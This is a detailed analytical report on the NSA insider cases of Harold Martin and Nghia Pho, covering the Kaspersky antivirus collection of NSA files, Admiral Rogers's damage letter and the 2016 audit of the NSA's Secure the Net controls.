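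Prosecutors never charged Martin with stealing the tools for the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has publicly shown that he was the group's source, knowingly or not. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, told Abdollah and Tucker, "I don't know if anybody knows other than the Russians", but added that even Russian involvement was uncertain. The investigation into the Shadow Brokers theft uncovered one of the largest known removals of classified material, but the theft itself has never been publicly solved.

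### What monitoring of his computer revealed

Bucalo wrote in the affidavit that monitoring of Martin's government computer had revealed notifications associated with @HAL_999999999. The government was therefore recording at least some of what he did at work, which complicates the usual description of him as undetected. The records also helped show that the account was his.

Bennett's summary does not identify the computer or explain when the monitoring took place. Martin was working for a Pentagon office at the time, so the computer was probably there and not at the NSA. Twitter notifications also come from the internet, which suggests the computer was unclassified. Officials may have searched stored records once they had his name, or they may have started monitoring him only then. In either case, the notifications were evidence about a Twitter account, not about copied documents.

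This kind of monitoring works much better on a named suspect. An analyst who has a name and a Twitter handle can search that person's records for the handle, and a match is strong evidence that the person uses the account. Without a name, the analyst has to decide in advance which events in everybody's records deserve a closer look. No sensible rule would flag Twitter notifications, because many honest people receive them at work, and the handle @HAL_999999999 would not have stood out until someone had a reason to find out who used it.

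The number of people makes the second task harder:

false alarms = innocent people monitored × share of them wrongly flagged

A rule that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the roughly 1.4 million people with Top Secret clearances each year would produce about 1,400 false alarms annually. Investigators would have to work through them to find one person like Martin, if the rule flagged him at all. A stricter rule would produce fewer false alarms but miss more thieves. There is also no single type of person to look for, as Defense One's *Data-Theft Arrest Shows that Insider Threat Remains Despite Post-Snowden Security Improvements* (2016) illustrates with Martin.

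Warning signs in his private life have the same weakness. Prosecutors said that he drank heavily and hid guns from his wife, and court records show that someone with his name was arrested for drunk driving in 2006. Many people with clearances drink too much and never steal a document, so these facts look significant mainly because we now know he kept secret documents at home.

A rule aimed at the copying itself would have had a better chance of detecting Martin. After his arrest became public, the cybersecurity expert James Lewis said in an Associated Press article that the monitoring introduced after Snowden should have alerted the NSA when someone was downloading material (Claims Journal, 2016). He said "We don't know" whether it had done so with Martin, but he rather doubted it. Government Executive (2016) had reported in September that Bill Evanina, the government's chief counterintelligence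 official, was "pretty confident" that the intelligence agencies could detect a theft on Snowden's scale. Martin was already in custody, but the public did not yet know about him. Once the arrest was public, Evanina still defended the reforms, but he told the Associated Press that anyone who decided to steal government data "will be successful at it".

Zetter's article later strengthened Lewis's doubt. Stewart Baker, another former general counsel of the NSA, had assumed that closer scrutiny inside the agency caught Martin. After learning about the messages to Kaspersky, he concluded that Martin "got caught because he was an idiot" (repeated in Reints, 2019, *Russian Software Firm Labeled U.S. Security Threat Helped Capture NSA Contractor*).

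## What Nghia Pho took home, and the damage the NSA reported

Pho's case left a much thinner public record than Martin's. He waived his right to an indictment, pleaded guilty two days after prosecutors filed the charge, and admitted to about three pages of facts. Most of what the public knows about the consequences comes from a letter in which the NSA's director told the court that the agency had abandoned important work because of Pho. The letter is better evidence of how the loss harmed the NSA than of what any adversary gained.

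### The facts Pho admitted

According to the plea agreement published by the Justice Department (2017), Pho worked as a developer in TAO from April 2006 until about 2016. From about 2010 to March 2015, he took home "documents and writings", on paper and in digital form, and kept them in several places in his house in Ellicott City, Maryland. Many had standard Top Secret and SCI markings. Pho admitted that he knew what they were and had no permission to keep them there.

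The single charge concerns what he had on or about 9 March 2015. In its *Information* (2017), the charging document that replaced an indictment, the Justice Department also sought forfeiture of government property seized from his house that month. He therefore probably stopped removing material because investigators had found him, not because he chose to. He remained an NSA employee into 2016, but neither document shows whether he still had access to secrets.

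Nobody has published how much Pho took. The court documents give no number of files, pages, devices or bytes, and the charge does not identify any document by title, date or subject. Prosecutors described the material as "massive troves", but the U.S. Department of Justice used no such phrase when it announced the plea. In Martin's case there was at least an estimate, though a poor one.

The facts Pho admitted also leave it unclear whether he took software. CyberScoop's *Former NSA employee sentenced to 66 months for taking home classified info* describes the material as hacking tools, and the NSA's director called it "sophisticated collection tools", but Pho admitted only to documents and writings. Those words might cover source code, and the two sides agreed that their statement left out some of what the government could have proved. Pho very probably did have tools at home, since the NSA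 was in a good position to know, but the evidence is the agency's account rather than his confession.

The plea agreement does not describe how Pho got anything out of the building, or mention removable media, bag searches or the computers he copied from.

### Performance reviews and promotion

Pho wrote in a letter to the judge, quoted in emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018), that he needed extra time at home, and information about his projects to "cut and paste", to write a good Employee Performance Assessment. He hoped to be promoted before he retired in 2019. A federal pension depends on the average of an employee's three best-paid years, so a late promotion would have raised his pension. He also complained that his colleagues were being promoted faster than he was.

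He gave the same reason at his sentencing, where he told the judge, "I do not betray this country," the Associated Press (2018) reported. Pho, a 68-year-old naturalised citizen born in Vietnam, spoke in unsteady English, which may make his story about struggling with written assessments a little more believable.

Prosecutors replied that the facts "belied" this explanation. They argued that nobody takes classified material home consistently for five years to work on an annual review. That argument is weak on its own, because reviews happen every year and Pho evidently kept failing to get the promotion he wanted. Their stronger argument was that some of the material in his house had nothing to do with his work or with any personnel evaluation. If so, the reviews cannot be the whole explanation. The public cannot check this because the items remain secret.

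Pho also claimed that he had handled the information carefully. Prosecutors answered that he had received years of training on where to store classified material and why. Emptywheel added that someone who wrote hacking software for a living should have understood better than most people how dangerous it was to put such files on his own computer.

Most likely, ambition led Pho to start taking material home but doesn't explain everything he kept. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to anyone, and his lawyer, Robert Bonsib, told the court that Pho had never tried to. His ambition and access would not have singled him out in advance, since many employees want a promotion and opening project files was part of his job.

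### Sixty-six months

The sentencing guidelines treated Pho much as they later treated Martin. The calculation in the plea agreement was:

29 (Top Secret material) + 2 (abuse of trust or special skill) − 3 (early guilty plea) = 28

For a defendant with no criminal record, level 28 meant a range of 78 to 97 months. The two sides also agreed that prosecutors could have charged several counts, and that convictions on those counts would have added five levels. The range would then have been 135 to 168 months, above the ten-year maximum for a single count. Pho therefore benefited considerably from the plea bargain before the judge heard any argument for leniency.

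Prosecutors asked for 96 months, as the agreement said they would. One of them, Thomas Windom, said that people tempted to do the same "need to know there is a stiff price to pay", according to CyberScoop. But a long sentence deters only people who expect to be caught, and Pho had been taking material home for about five years.

The defence asked for a much shorter sentence, possibly served at home. Bonsib compared his client with David Petraeus, the former CIA director, who had given classified information to his biographer. Petraeus pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years of probation and a $100,000 fine. Judge Russell sentenced Pho to 66 months, a year below the bottom of the guideline range, and emptywheel thought the Petraeus comparison had persuaded him. Russell also recommended English classes, vocational training and mental health treatment for Pho.

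### Admiral Rogers's letter to the court

The plea agreement allowed prosecutors to tell the judge about the harm Pho had done, including what the government had spent investigating everything he kept. The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, gave the agency's account of the harm in a letter to Russell on 5 March (NSA, 2018). Prosecutors filed it with their sentencing memorandum that September.

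Rogers's central argument, which prosecutors later repeated in Martin's case, was that once someone breaks the rules for storing a secret, the government can no longer be confident that it is still secret, whether or not an outsider has seen it. Once the government loses "positive control", Rogers wrote, it "must often treat the material as compromised" and act accordingly. He did not define positive control, but he evidently meant knowing where every copy is and who can get at it.

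"Compromised" can mean that an adversary has the secret, or that the owner can no longer assume that no adversary has it. Rogers's rule requires only the second. A digital file looks the same after someone copies it, so its owner may never be able to establish that an adversary has it.

Acting on a mere possibility can be quite rational. Rogers gave the reasoning only in words, but a simple version of it would be:

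abandon a technique if p × L > C

Here p is the probability that an adversary has learned of the technique, L is the loss if the agency goes on using it after that, and C is what the agency loses by giving it up. If L is ten times C, the agency should abandon the technique as soon as p exceeds 10 percent. L can be very large in intelligence work, because an adversary who recognises a technique can block it wherever the agency uses it, or feed the agency false information. Rogers called the techniques in the material Pho took home "force multipliers" because the NSA used them against many targets, so losing one could put many sources of intelligence at risk.

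Rogers said that in Pho's case, a large volume of collection tools had sat unprotected, partly on devices connected to the internet. Under that rule, this "left the NSA with no choice but to abandon certain important initiatives". The agency also had to account for everything that had been exposed. Rogers called that work "tremendously expensive" and said it took resources away from intelligence gathering, including the development of new techniques.

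The last harm Rogers listed was a loss of trust among colleagues and with other agencies, the armed forces and foreign partners. He compared the disruption to stopping surgeons in the middle of an operation to check whether an instrument is sterile. This is the least concrete part of the letter. Rogers predicted that partners would consider the breach when deciding what to share in future, but he gave no example of a partner that had withheld anything.

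### How firm is the rule?

The word "often" matters, because the NSA apparently responded differently to at least one other exposure. Fortune reported in 2016, from unnamed sources, that after the agency discovered that someone had left a different set of its tools exposed, it tuned its sensors to detect other parties using them. That could have helped it identify what rival powers were trying to hack. So an agency that suspects a compromise can sometimes learn from it by monitoring. But sensors miss an adversary who uses the tools where the agency can't see, or who only studies them in order to defend against them.

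Government lawyers later relied on Rogers's sentence in a more prominent case. In August 2022 agents seized just over 100 documents with classification markings from the premises of Donald Trump, then a former president. A judge barred investigators from using them while an outside reviewer examined the seized material. The Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for a Partial Stay Pending Appeal* (2022) argued that intelligence officials could not properly assess the risk to national security separately from the criminal investigation. A footnote, reproduced in emptywheel's *Trust* (2022), quoted Rogers on the loss of positive control.

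According to the footnote, investigators would first assess how likely it was that others had accessed the documents, and the intelligence agencies would then decide whether they needed to treat "certain sources and methods" as compromised. Emptywheel read it more strongly, as requiring the agencies to act as if the files were already compromised. On the footnote's wording, losing control of a secret obliges the government to investigate, and the remedy depends on what it finds. That is more sensible than abandoning everything automatically, but it works only if there is evidence for investigators to find.

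### Why late discovery is expensive

Rogers wrote that the cost of a response depends on the type and volume of the material. The volume in Pho's house presumably grew between 2010 and 2015, so if the NSA had caught him in the first year, it would have had fewer tools to replace and fewer files to account for. Rogers himself did not discuss how long the NSA took to discover Pho or what an earlier discovery would have saved.

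Delay also makes it harder to lower p. Investigators who find a stray disk after one day have only that day to account for, but after five years they have to work out whether anyone entered the house or broke into the computer at any time in that period, and many of the records that could have shown this may be gone. An agency that can't rule out a theft may lose nearly as much as one that has confirmed it.

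If the NSA had caught Pho a week after he brought a file home, it would have protected whatever he had not yet taken, but it would still have lost that file's secrets if an outsider had copied it from his computer on the first evening. Internet-connected devices make such copying easier because a stranger can reach them without visiting the house.

The expense of the accounting, which Rogers described as an "arduous task", may mean that the NSA lacked a complete log of what Pho had copied. Or the hard part may have been working out what each exposed item would reveal to an adversary. An AI developer whose model weights were stolen would have less of this work to do, because it would already know exactly what the copy contained.

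### The limits of a victim's statement

Rogers's statement that the NSA abandoned initiatives is credible, because he had direct knowledge of the programmes his agency had dropped and the admission reflected poorly on it. But he didn't name an adversary or an initiative, or state any sum of money. Secrecy may well have kept him from giving these details, but without them nobody outside the government can judge whether the response was proportionate.

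Rogers was also writing to influence Pho's sentence, and he closed by asking the court to recognize the harm to the NSA's loyal staff. He had led the agency since April 2014, and Pho was still taking material home during Rogers's first eleven months in charge. Rogers had little reason to dwell on the agency's failure to notice, and he didn't. Because Pho pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which his lawyers could question witnesses about the damage. Pho's lawyer, Bonsib, conceded that the thefts had created "risk and potential damage", but maintained that Pho had never hurt anyone.

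The plea agreement might have produced a figure for the NSA's losses, because Pho agreed to repay his victims, including the NSA, in full, with the amount to be settled before sentencing. The U.S. Department of Justice mentioned no restitution when it announced the sentence.

That announcement also went further than Rogers, who had written mostly of techniques "placed at risk" and materials "subjected" to compromise. Robert Hur, the US Attorney, said Pho had "compromised" some of the country's most closely held types of intelligence, and John Demers, who headed the department's national security division, said some capabilities had become unusable. Both statements are consistent with the NSA having retired its own tools as a precaution. Neither official said a foreign government had obtained them.

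The damage Pho did is also hard to separate from the damage done by others. By March 2018 the Shadow Brokers had published many of TAO's tools, and investigators had found Martin's hoard. If a tool was both in Pho's house and in the Shadow Brokers' files, the NSA would have had to abandon it anyway. Rogers attributed the abandoned initiatives to Pho alone and did not mention the other losses. Emptywheel has written that Pho, like Martin, is believed to be a source of the Shadow Brokers' files, but nobody has publicly proved it. CyberScoop corrected its report of the sentencing to say that any connection between Pho and the Shadow Brokers was unclear.

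The official account also omits what happened to the material between the day Pho brought it home and the day investigators seized it. Krebs on Security (2017) pointed out that this was missing from both the press release on his plea and the charging document. Unnamed officials had already given reporters an explanation involving the Russian antivirus software on his home computer.

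## How Kaspersky antivirus exposed NSA files on a home computer

In the autumn of 2014, antivirus software on a home computer near Baltimore sent its maker, the Moscow company Kaspersky Lab, an archive of what appeared to be NSA hacking tools. Kaspersky has admitted this. The computer was very probably Pho's, although no court or agency has publicly confirmed it. Anonymous officials told American newspapers that Russian intelligence obtained the files, and that the NSA found out from Israeli spies who had broken into Kaspersky's network. Nobody has published the evidence for those claims.

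### How antivirus software sends files to its maker

Antivirus software must be able to read every file on a computer, because any of them might be malicious. It compares the files with signatures, which are search terms for known or suspected malware. As The Intercept's *How Russian Firm Might Have Siphoned Tools From the NSA* (2017) explains, a signature can be a file name, a keyword, a snippet of code or a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. When a file matches an ordinary signature, the program isolates or deletes the file and alerts the customer or records the match in a log.

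A silent signature looks for the same things without alerting the customer. The program sends a copy of any matching file to the company, where an analyst can examine it. Kaspersky also calls these test signatures, because they can show whether a search term is catching harmless files. They can also be used to look for the rest of a set of attack tools after one part has been found. Customers accept this collection in the terms of service. The American company Symantec also uses silent signatures.

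Kaspersky's products report suspicious programs to the company through the Kaspersky Security Network, a cloud service launched in 2008. When the scanner finds such a program, it sends the file's name, its hash and a list of what the program is trying to do. Analysts who want the file itself then write a silent signature to collect it. A former US intelligence analyst told The Intercept that only professional ethics kept the company from taking other files, "a moral limitation, not a technical one". The same is true of any antivirus company that can collect files from its customers.

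In a February 2012 document that Snowden leaked, the NSA told its hackers not to put new spying software on machines running recent Kaspersky products, because of the products' cloud function. According to the former analyst, hackers needed special permission to break into such a machine. A TAO developer therefore had strong reason to keep the agency's tools away from Kaspersky's software.

### What Kaspersky found in its records

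Kaspersky began investigating the Equation Group, its name for a hacking group widely identified with the NSA, in March 2014 and announced the group's existence in February 2015. When American newspapers accused the company of helping Russian spies in October 2017, it reviewed its records of Equation Group detections. It published the results that November in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*.

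The analysts began with silent signatures that had matched files in September 2014. Some were very poor, including one that had matched almost 1.5 million times that month, so the analysts started with the signatures that had the fewest matches and worked up. They eventually reached one that had matched many times in a short period on a single computer. The matches came from a 7-Zip archive, a compressed file that can hold many others. Other files on the machine suggested that its user helped to develop malware.

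Kaspersky dates the incident from 11 September to 17 November 2014. It counted 37 unique files and 218 detected objects on the computer, including programs and archives containing Equation Group malware. It did not explain how it counted objects, but the 218 may include repeated detections of the same file. Neither number measures how much the user had taken from the NSA, because the scanner counted only files that matched a signature.

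Besides the hacking tools that Kaspersky's signatures targeted, the archive held four Word documents with classification markings and what appeared to be the tools' source code. According to Kaspersky, none of the documents had matched a signature, and the software collected them only because it uploaded the whole archive. That is plausible, because malware often arrives inside archives and an analyst has a legitimate reason to want the whole archive as well as the malware.

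The analyst who opened the archive reported it to the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered its deletion. In a summary of the investigation, Kaspersky Lab (2017) said that staff removed the archive, the source code and anything that appeared to be classified "within days", and that they did not share the archive with any third party. The company kept the malicious programs, which it could use to improve its detection. It also told its analysts to delete any classified material they collected by accident in future.

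Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who founded a security firm, thought the deletion made sense if the files had US classification markings, because anyone who knowingly kept them would risk arrest. But he wanted Kaspersky to release logs with the exact dates of the upload and the deletion, according to The Intercept's *NSA Worker's Software Piracy May Have Exposed Him To Russian Spies*. Those dates are unclear. Kaspersky's summary says the archive was collected after the user installed pirated software in the autumn, but according to its full report, analysts came across the archive while checking detections from September.

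Kaspersky does not claim to have told the US government what it had found. Rob Graham, the founder of another security firm, told The Intercept that telling the government would have been "fraught with peril". A warning would also have alerted the NSA to the exposure in 2014. In 2016 Kaspersky reportedly did send the NSA a tip about Martin.

The file paths in Kaspersky's records indicated that the user had plugged one or more removable drives into the computer. If the computer was Pho's, this is the best public evidence that he used removable media, but it shows only that he connected the drives at home, not how the files got onto them.

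### Was it Pho's computer?

Kaspersky has never named the user. It says its software anonymises some customer information, and that it could trace the computer only to a block of internet addresses that Verizon apparently used for customers in and around Baltimore. It also refused, on privacy grounds, to publish the names of the detected files unless the computer's owner or a legal authority asked for them.

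Several details point to Pho. His house in Ellicott City is in the Baltimore area, and the detections fall within the period when he was taking material home. Some of the files were "debug" versions, or software still in development, and Pho was a developer. Anonymous officials had told The New York Times that he had Kaspersky's software on his home computer, as Krebs on Security noted after his plea. Kaspersky told Reuters that it assumed the incident in its records was the one in the newspapers (*Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code*, 2017).

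The identification is still an inference. BuzzFeed News' *An NSA Hacker's Guilty Plea Closes A Chapter In The Kaspersky Saga* pointed out that the court documents do not connect Pho with Kaspersky. The first press accounts placed the theft in 2015, which conflicts with Kaspersky's records, and The Wall Street Journal called the victim a contractor, although Pho was an employee.

Kaspersky suggested that the reporters' sources had confused the dates. Both dates could also be right if the company collected the files in 2014 and Russian hackers obtained them in 2015. The computer was very probably Pho's, because it is hard to believe that a second person near Baltimore was keeping unfinished NSA tools and classified documents on a computer with Kaspersky's software in the same few months.

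### The pirated copy of Microsoft Office

Kaspersky's analysts also looked at all the other alerts from the computer and found that outsiders may have had a way into it that did not involve Kaspersky. According to their report, a pirated copy of Microsoft Office 2013 installed a backdoor, a program that lets someone else control a computer remotely, on 4 October 2014. The user had also downloaded a tool for activating Office without paying for it.

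Kaspersky believes the user had switched off the antivirus program, because the program already recognised this backdoor and would have blocked it. When the user switched the program back on, it detected the backdoor and stopped it from contacting a known malicious website. Anyone using the backdoor therefore had to act while the program was off, and Kaspersky does not know how long that was. The infection may also have begun before 4 October, because the program could not have recorded it while switched off.

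Nobody can tell from the backdoor who might have used it. Criminals had been able to buy it on Russian forums since 2011. Its control servers were registered at the time to a "Zhou Lou" in Hunan, China, but that name could easily have been invented.

Over two months, the antivirus program also raised 121 alerts unrelated to the Equation Group. That count may overstate how heavily the computer was infected. Many entries on the published list are password-extraction tools and exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), which a developer of hacking tools might keep on purpose. Others are adware, a common nuisance. Kaspersky could not determine whether any of this software ran while its antivirus was off.

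Williams told The Intercept that a TAO developer must know the dangers of pirated software, and that using it on a computer with the agency's tools was "mind-blowing". The story is also convenient for Kaspersky, because it offers a way Russian hackers could have stolen the files without the company's involvement. Kaspersky published the hash of the infected installer, which lets other researchers check that the file is malicious but not that anyone ran it on this computer.

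### Reports of Russian and Israeli spying

The Wall Street Journal first reported the theft on 5 October 2017. A Reuters account of that article, published by Arab News as *Russian hackers get US cyber defense details from NSA* (2017), attributes the theft to hackers backed by the Russian government. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Kaspersky's software might have let the hackers find the files on the home computer.

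Five days later The New York Times reported Israel's role, in a story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017). The story said Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014. From there they watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation.

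In the Washington Post's slightly different version, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Israel tipped off the NSA* (2017), the Israelis found NSA hacking tools on Kaspersky's network in 2015 and told the agency. NSA investigators then established that the Russian government had the tools, and narrowed their search to a TAO employee who used Kaspersky's software at home. One person familiar with the case said of the employee, "There wasn't any malice."

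The difference matters because Kaspersky's account can explain the Post's version of what the Israelis saw. The company kept the malicious programs after deleting the archive, so an intruder could have found NSA tools on its network in 2015 even if its staff had done nothing wrong. Evidence that Russian government hackers were running searches would be much more damning. Neither newspaper explained how the Israelis knew that the searchers worked for the Russian government rather than Kaspersky.

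No US agency appears to have publicly confirmed any of this. The NSA and the White House declined to comment to The New York Times. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, repeated the story at a hearing that November, but he attributed it to the newspaper (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). At the same hearing, Jeanette Manfra of the Department of Homeland Security testified that the government had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky had facilitated a breach of government information systems. Pho's home computer was not a government system, so her testimony neither supports nor contradicts the reports about him.

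### Innocent and guilty explanations

Searches for NSA code names are not proof of espionage. Programmers sometimes leave such names in their software, and the Equation Group's files contained several, including STRAITACID and DRINKPARSLEY. Antivirus researchers commonly use such distinctive words in signatures because they do not appear in ordinary programs. Someone watching an analyst's screen could have seen searches for secret American code names when the analyst was only looking for malware.

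Kaspersky offered another possible source of confusion. In 2015 one of its analysts wrote a signature to detect malware that stole files with "secret" or its Georgian equivalent in their names. The signature contained both words, and a spy who saw it on the analyst's screen might have mistaken it for a search for secret documents. But this explains less than the code names do, since The New York Times described searches for particular American programmes.

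Dave Aitel, the former NSA computer scientist, called it "ridiculous" to think Kaspersky had found the code names by chance. He told The Intercept that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, probably knew what it wanted and had someone inside the company search for it. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought this would have been a crazy risk for a business, because rival companies routinely take Kaspersky's signatures apart to see what they detect. Aitel replied that the company could have sent the incriminating signatures to only a few customers.

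The NSA may already have the evidence to settle this argument. Kaspersky says it detected Equation Group files on several more computers after February 2015, apparently in the same range of internet addresses as the original one. These computers looked like decoys. The Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA had run such controlled experiments and concluded that somebody was using the software to spy. Kaspersky maintains it took only suspicious programs from the decoys, and no documents.

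Graham described a simple way to test that claim. An investigator could put a document with a "top secret" marking but no malicious code on a decoy computer and see whether Kaspersky's software copied it. If it did, the company would have no good excuse. The government has not published the result of any such test.

Even if Kaspersky collected the files innocently, Russian intelligence could have obtained them through an agent on the company's staff, by breaking into its servers or by intercepting the files in transit. Kaspersky says it encrypts files in transit and does not decrypt them for the government. Andrei Soldatov, an expert on Russian surveillance, told The Washington Post he was very sceptical that the FSB could not read the company's data. Kaspersky also says it has found no intruders in its network other than those who broke in during 2014, but its engineers took months to notice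 them and could have missed others.

Kaspersky was investigating itself when it wrote its report, and its American business was in danger. In the full report, it said the analysts were of non-Russian origin and worked outside Russia, but in the summary it said only that the team included such people. In an October 2017 statement quoted by The Intercept, the company had denied any knowledge of "the situation in question". It then acknowledged on 25 October that it had taken the source code and that its chief executive had ordered the deletion three years earlier.

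The least flattering parts of the report are therefore the most credible. Kaspersky had no reason to invent a story that it collected NSA source code and classified documents from a customer. Its assurances that it deleted the archive quickly and gave it to nobody deserve less weight because outsiders cannot check them.

The Russian theft is plausible. Three major newspapers reported it, but they relied on anonymous officials who may have been the same people or had the same briefings, so the reports can't be counted as independent confirmations. The evidence that Kaspersky knowingly helped is even weaker. The New York Times wrote that it was unclear whether Eugene Kaspersky or his employees had been complicit.

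### When the NSA found out

The published dates for the discovery are more than a year apart:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 November 2014 | Israeli hackers are inside Kaspersky's network | Technical evidence for the date; anonymous officials for the Israeli role |
| March 2015 | Investigators seize government property from Pho's house | Court record |
| Summer 2015 | Officials discover that a TAO employee has removed hacking tools | Anonymous official speaking in November 2016 |
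| Spring 2016 | The NSA discovers the Russian theft | Anonymous sources speaking in October 2017 |

The summer date comes from a Washington Post article quoted in emptywheel's *Trump Versus the [Dead-Ender] Spooks* (2016), which appeared a year before Pho's name became public. The spring date comes from The Wall Street Journal. DW's *Russian hackers stole US secrets from NSA* (2017) gives the same date but takes it from the Journal's story.

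If all the accounts concern Pho, the summer date is too late for the discovery of classified material at his home, because investigators had already seized government property there in March. The official may have meant when the agency worked out how serious the breach was, or may have misremembered the date.

The spring date probably refers instead to when the NSA connected the Russian theft with the worker's computer, which is how The Intercept summarized the Journal's reporting. Investigators could have known for a year that Pho had kept files at home before they learned, or came to believe, that Russia had copies. The New York Times also reported that officials learned of the theft in 2015 but understood the role of Kaspersky's software only later.

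What first led investigators to Pho is less clear. According to The Washington Post, the Israeli tip set off the search that ended with him. That fits the court record only if the tip arrived by early March 2015, which is possible because the Israelis had been inside Kaspersky's network since at least November 2014. If the tip came later, something else led investigators to Pho, and it is not described in the court documents.

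In none of these accounts does the NSA discover the loss by monitoring its own computers. If the Post is right, the agency learned of it only because an ally had hacked a foreign company, saw NSA tools on its network, and told the agency. Pho had been taking material home for roughly four years by the time of Kaspersky's first detection, and the seizure at his house came about six months later.

### The US bans on Kaspersky

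On 13 September 2017, shortly before the newspaper stories appeared, the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. Congress then passed a ban covering the whole federal government, which took effect in October 2018. The New York Times reported that the September order drew largely on what the Israelis had found. In public, officials cited the risk that Russia could exploit the software's access to government computers.

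Kaspersky sued, arguing that the department had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had relied overwhelmingly on "uncorroborated news reports" (Kaspersky Lab, 2017). In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuits against both bans. The judges did not have to decide whether Kaspersky had helped anyone steal NSA files, because the case over the law depended on whether Congress had meant to punish the company or to protect federal computers.

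In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to private customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) barred Kaspersky from making new sales agreements in the United States starting 20 July, and from supplying updates or running its cloud network there starting 29 September. The bureau argued that Russian law obliges the company to help the FSB, and that its software could find sensitive files and send them to Russia. The bureau did not mention the NSA files in its published reasons.

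Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data about Americans and proposed safeguards, which the bureau rejected as inadequate. The company then announced that it would begin closing its US operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable (International Trade Insights, 2024).

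## What the NSA's controls on copying could and could not see

The NSA overhauled its controls on copying while Martin and Pho were still taking material home. After learning in June 2013 that Snowden had removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, it began Secure the Net, a programme of 40 security initiatives. Three years later, auditors found that some of the most important initiatives had failed, and that before the programme began, the NSA had not known how many people it had authorised to copy data onto removable media.

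### Secure the Net

The 40 initiatives were meant to tighten control of computers and data and to increase oversight of staff. The NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that 34 were complete. Three months earlier, investigators had seized government property from Pho's house.

According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), many of the initiatives were still incomplete in July 2014, including some that the committee thought relatively simple. Four were still unfinished in August 2016.

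The committee also named three measures that would have "dramatically reduced" what Snowden could take, or stopped him altogether:

- software that detects the malicious use of bulk-downloading tools
- workstations with removable media physically disabled, unless the user needs it for work
- a rule that two people must take part in any transfer of data by removable media

The NSA evidently did not have these measures fully in place before June 2013. By then, Pho had been taking material home for about three years, and Martin had been at the NSA for about a year. During that time, an ordinary workstation may well have accepted a thumb drive from someone with no reason to use one.

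The three measures would have worked better against some thieves than others. Software that detects bulk downloads could catch someone who copies thousands of files in a night, but it would probably miss someone who copies a few at a time for years. Disabling the ports would stop both from copying files to removable media, unless their jobs required it, but it would not stop them from printing.

### The 2016 audit

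Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. Auditors worked from January to July 2016 and published the results on 29 August as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2016). The FBI had searched Martin's house two days earlier, after the audit work had ended.

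They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They examined seven of the 40 initiatives, the ones they thought mattered most for securing the network and overseeing privileged users (people with more system access than ordinary work needs, such as administrators). Because they chose the seven this way, their results do not show how well the other 33 went.

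| Initiative | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
| Count the system administrators | Effective | The NSA counted them and withdrew access from people who did not need it |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
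| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partial | The rule did not cover all high-risk users |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Ineffective | The monitoring technology was incomplete |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Ineffective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Ineffective | The number rose |

The auditors did not examine the two-person rule for removable media, although the House committee described it as part of Secure the Net. The two-person initiative in the table covered access to server rooms. The audit therefore does not show whether the NSA had implemented the removable-media rule, the control that would most directly have obstructed someone with a thumb drive.

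### The three failures

The NSA had not fully installed the technology it needed to oversee privileged users. The government blacked out most of the details, so the public cannot tell which users or activities the monitoring missed. Auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General wanted automated monitoring of all system and network administrators. The NSA agreed in principle, but its plan still did not cover everyone with privileged access, and the auditors asked it to respond again.

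Gaps in monitoring administrators are especially serious because an administrator can often open other people's files and may be able to alter any record of it. Martin reportedly set up accounts for TAO, work that normally requires privileged access.

The NSA recorded its reduction in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month after Snowden's disclosures began. Auditors repeatedly asked for the numbers before and after the reduction, but officials could not document them. They had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply, but let others keep theirs without applying. The agency reported the result as a reduction, though the auditors thought it should have been the starting point for one. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards.

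Data transfer agents are people the NSA authorises to move data to or from its systems on removable media. The agency had kept its list of these agents by hand too, and the list had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. Officials gave the auditors an estimate of the original number of agents but admitted they could not support it.

In January 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted this authority to submit a new application. By March it had received fewer applications than its estimate of the previous number of agents, so it declared the reduction complete. The number of approved agents grew over the next twelve months.

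The agency's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the exercise was meant to identify and vet the agents and was never designed to reduce their number. That aim is reasonable, and a well-vetted list may be more useful than a short one, but the initiative's stated goal was to reduce the number, and the NSA had recorded it as complete.

Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel, found the loss of both lists suspicious. In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* (2017), she suggested that someone at the NSA had made the lists unavailable, that they had never really existed, or that an adversary had made them unusable to hide who else could take secrets out. There is no public evidence of sabotage, and careless record-keeping is a simpler explanation, since people maintained both lists by hand.

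### Why an agency needs to know who may copy

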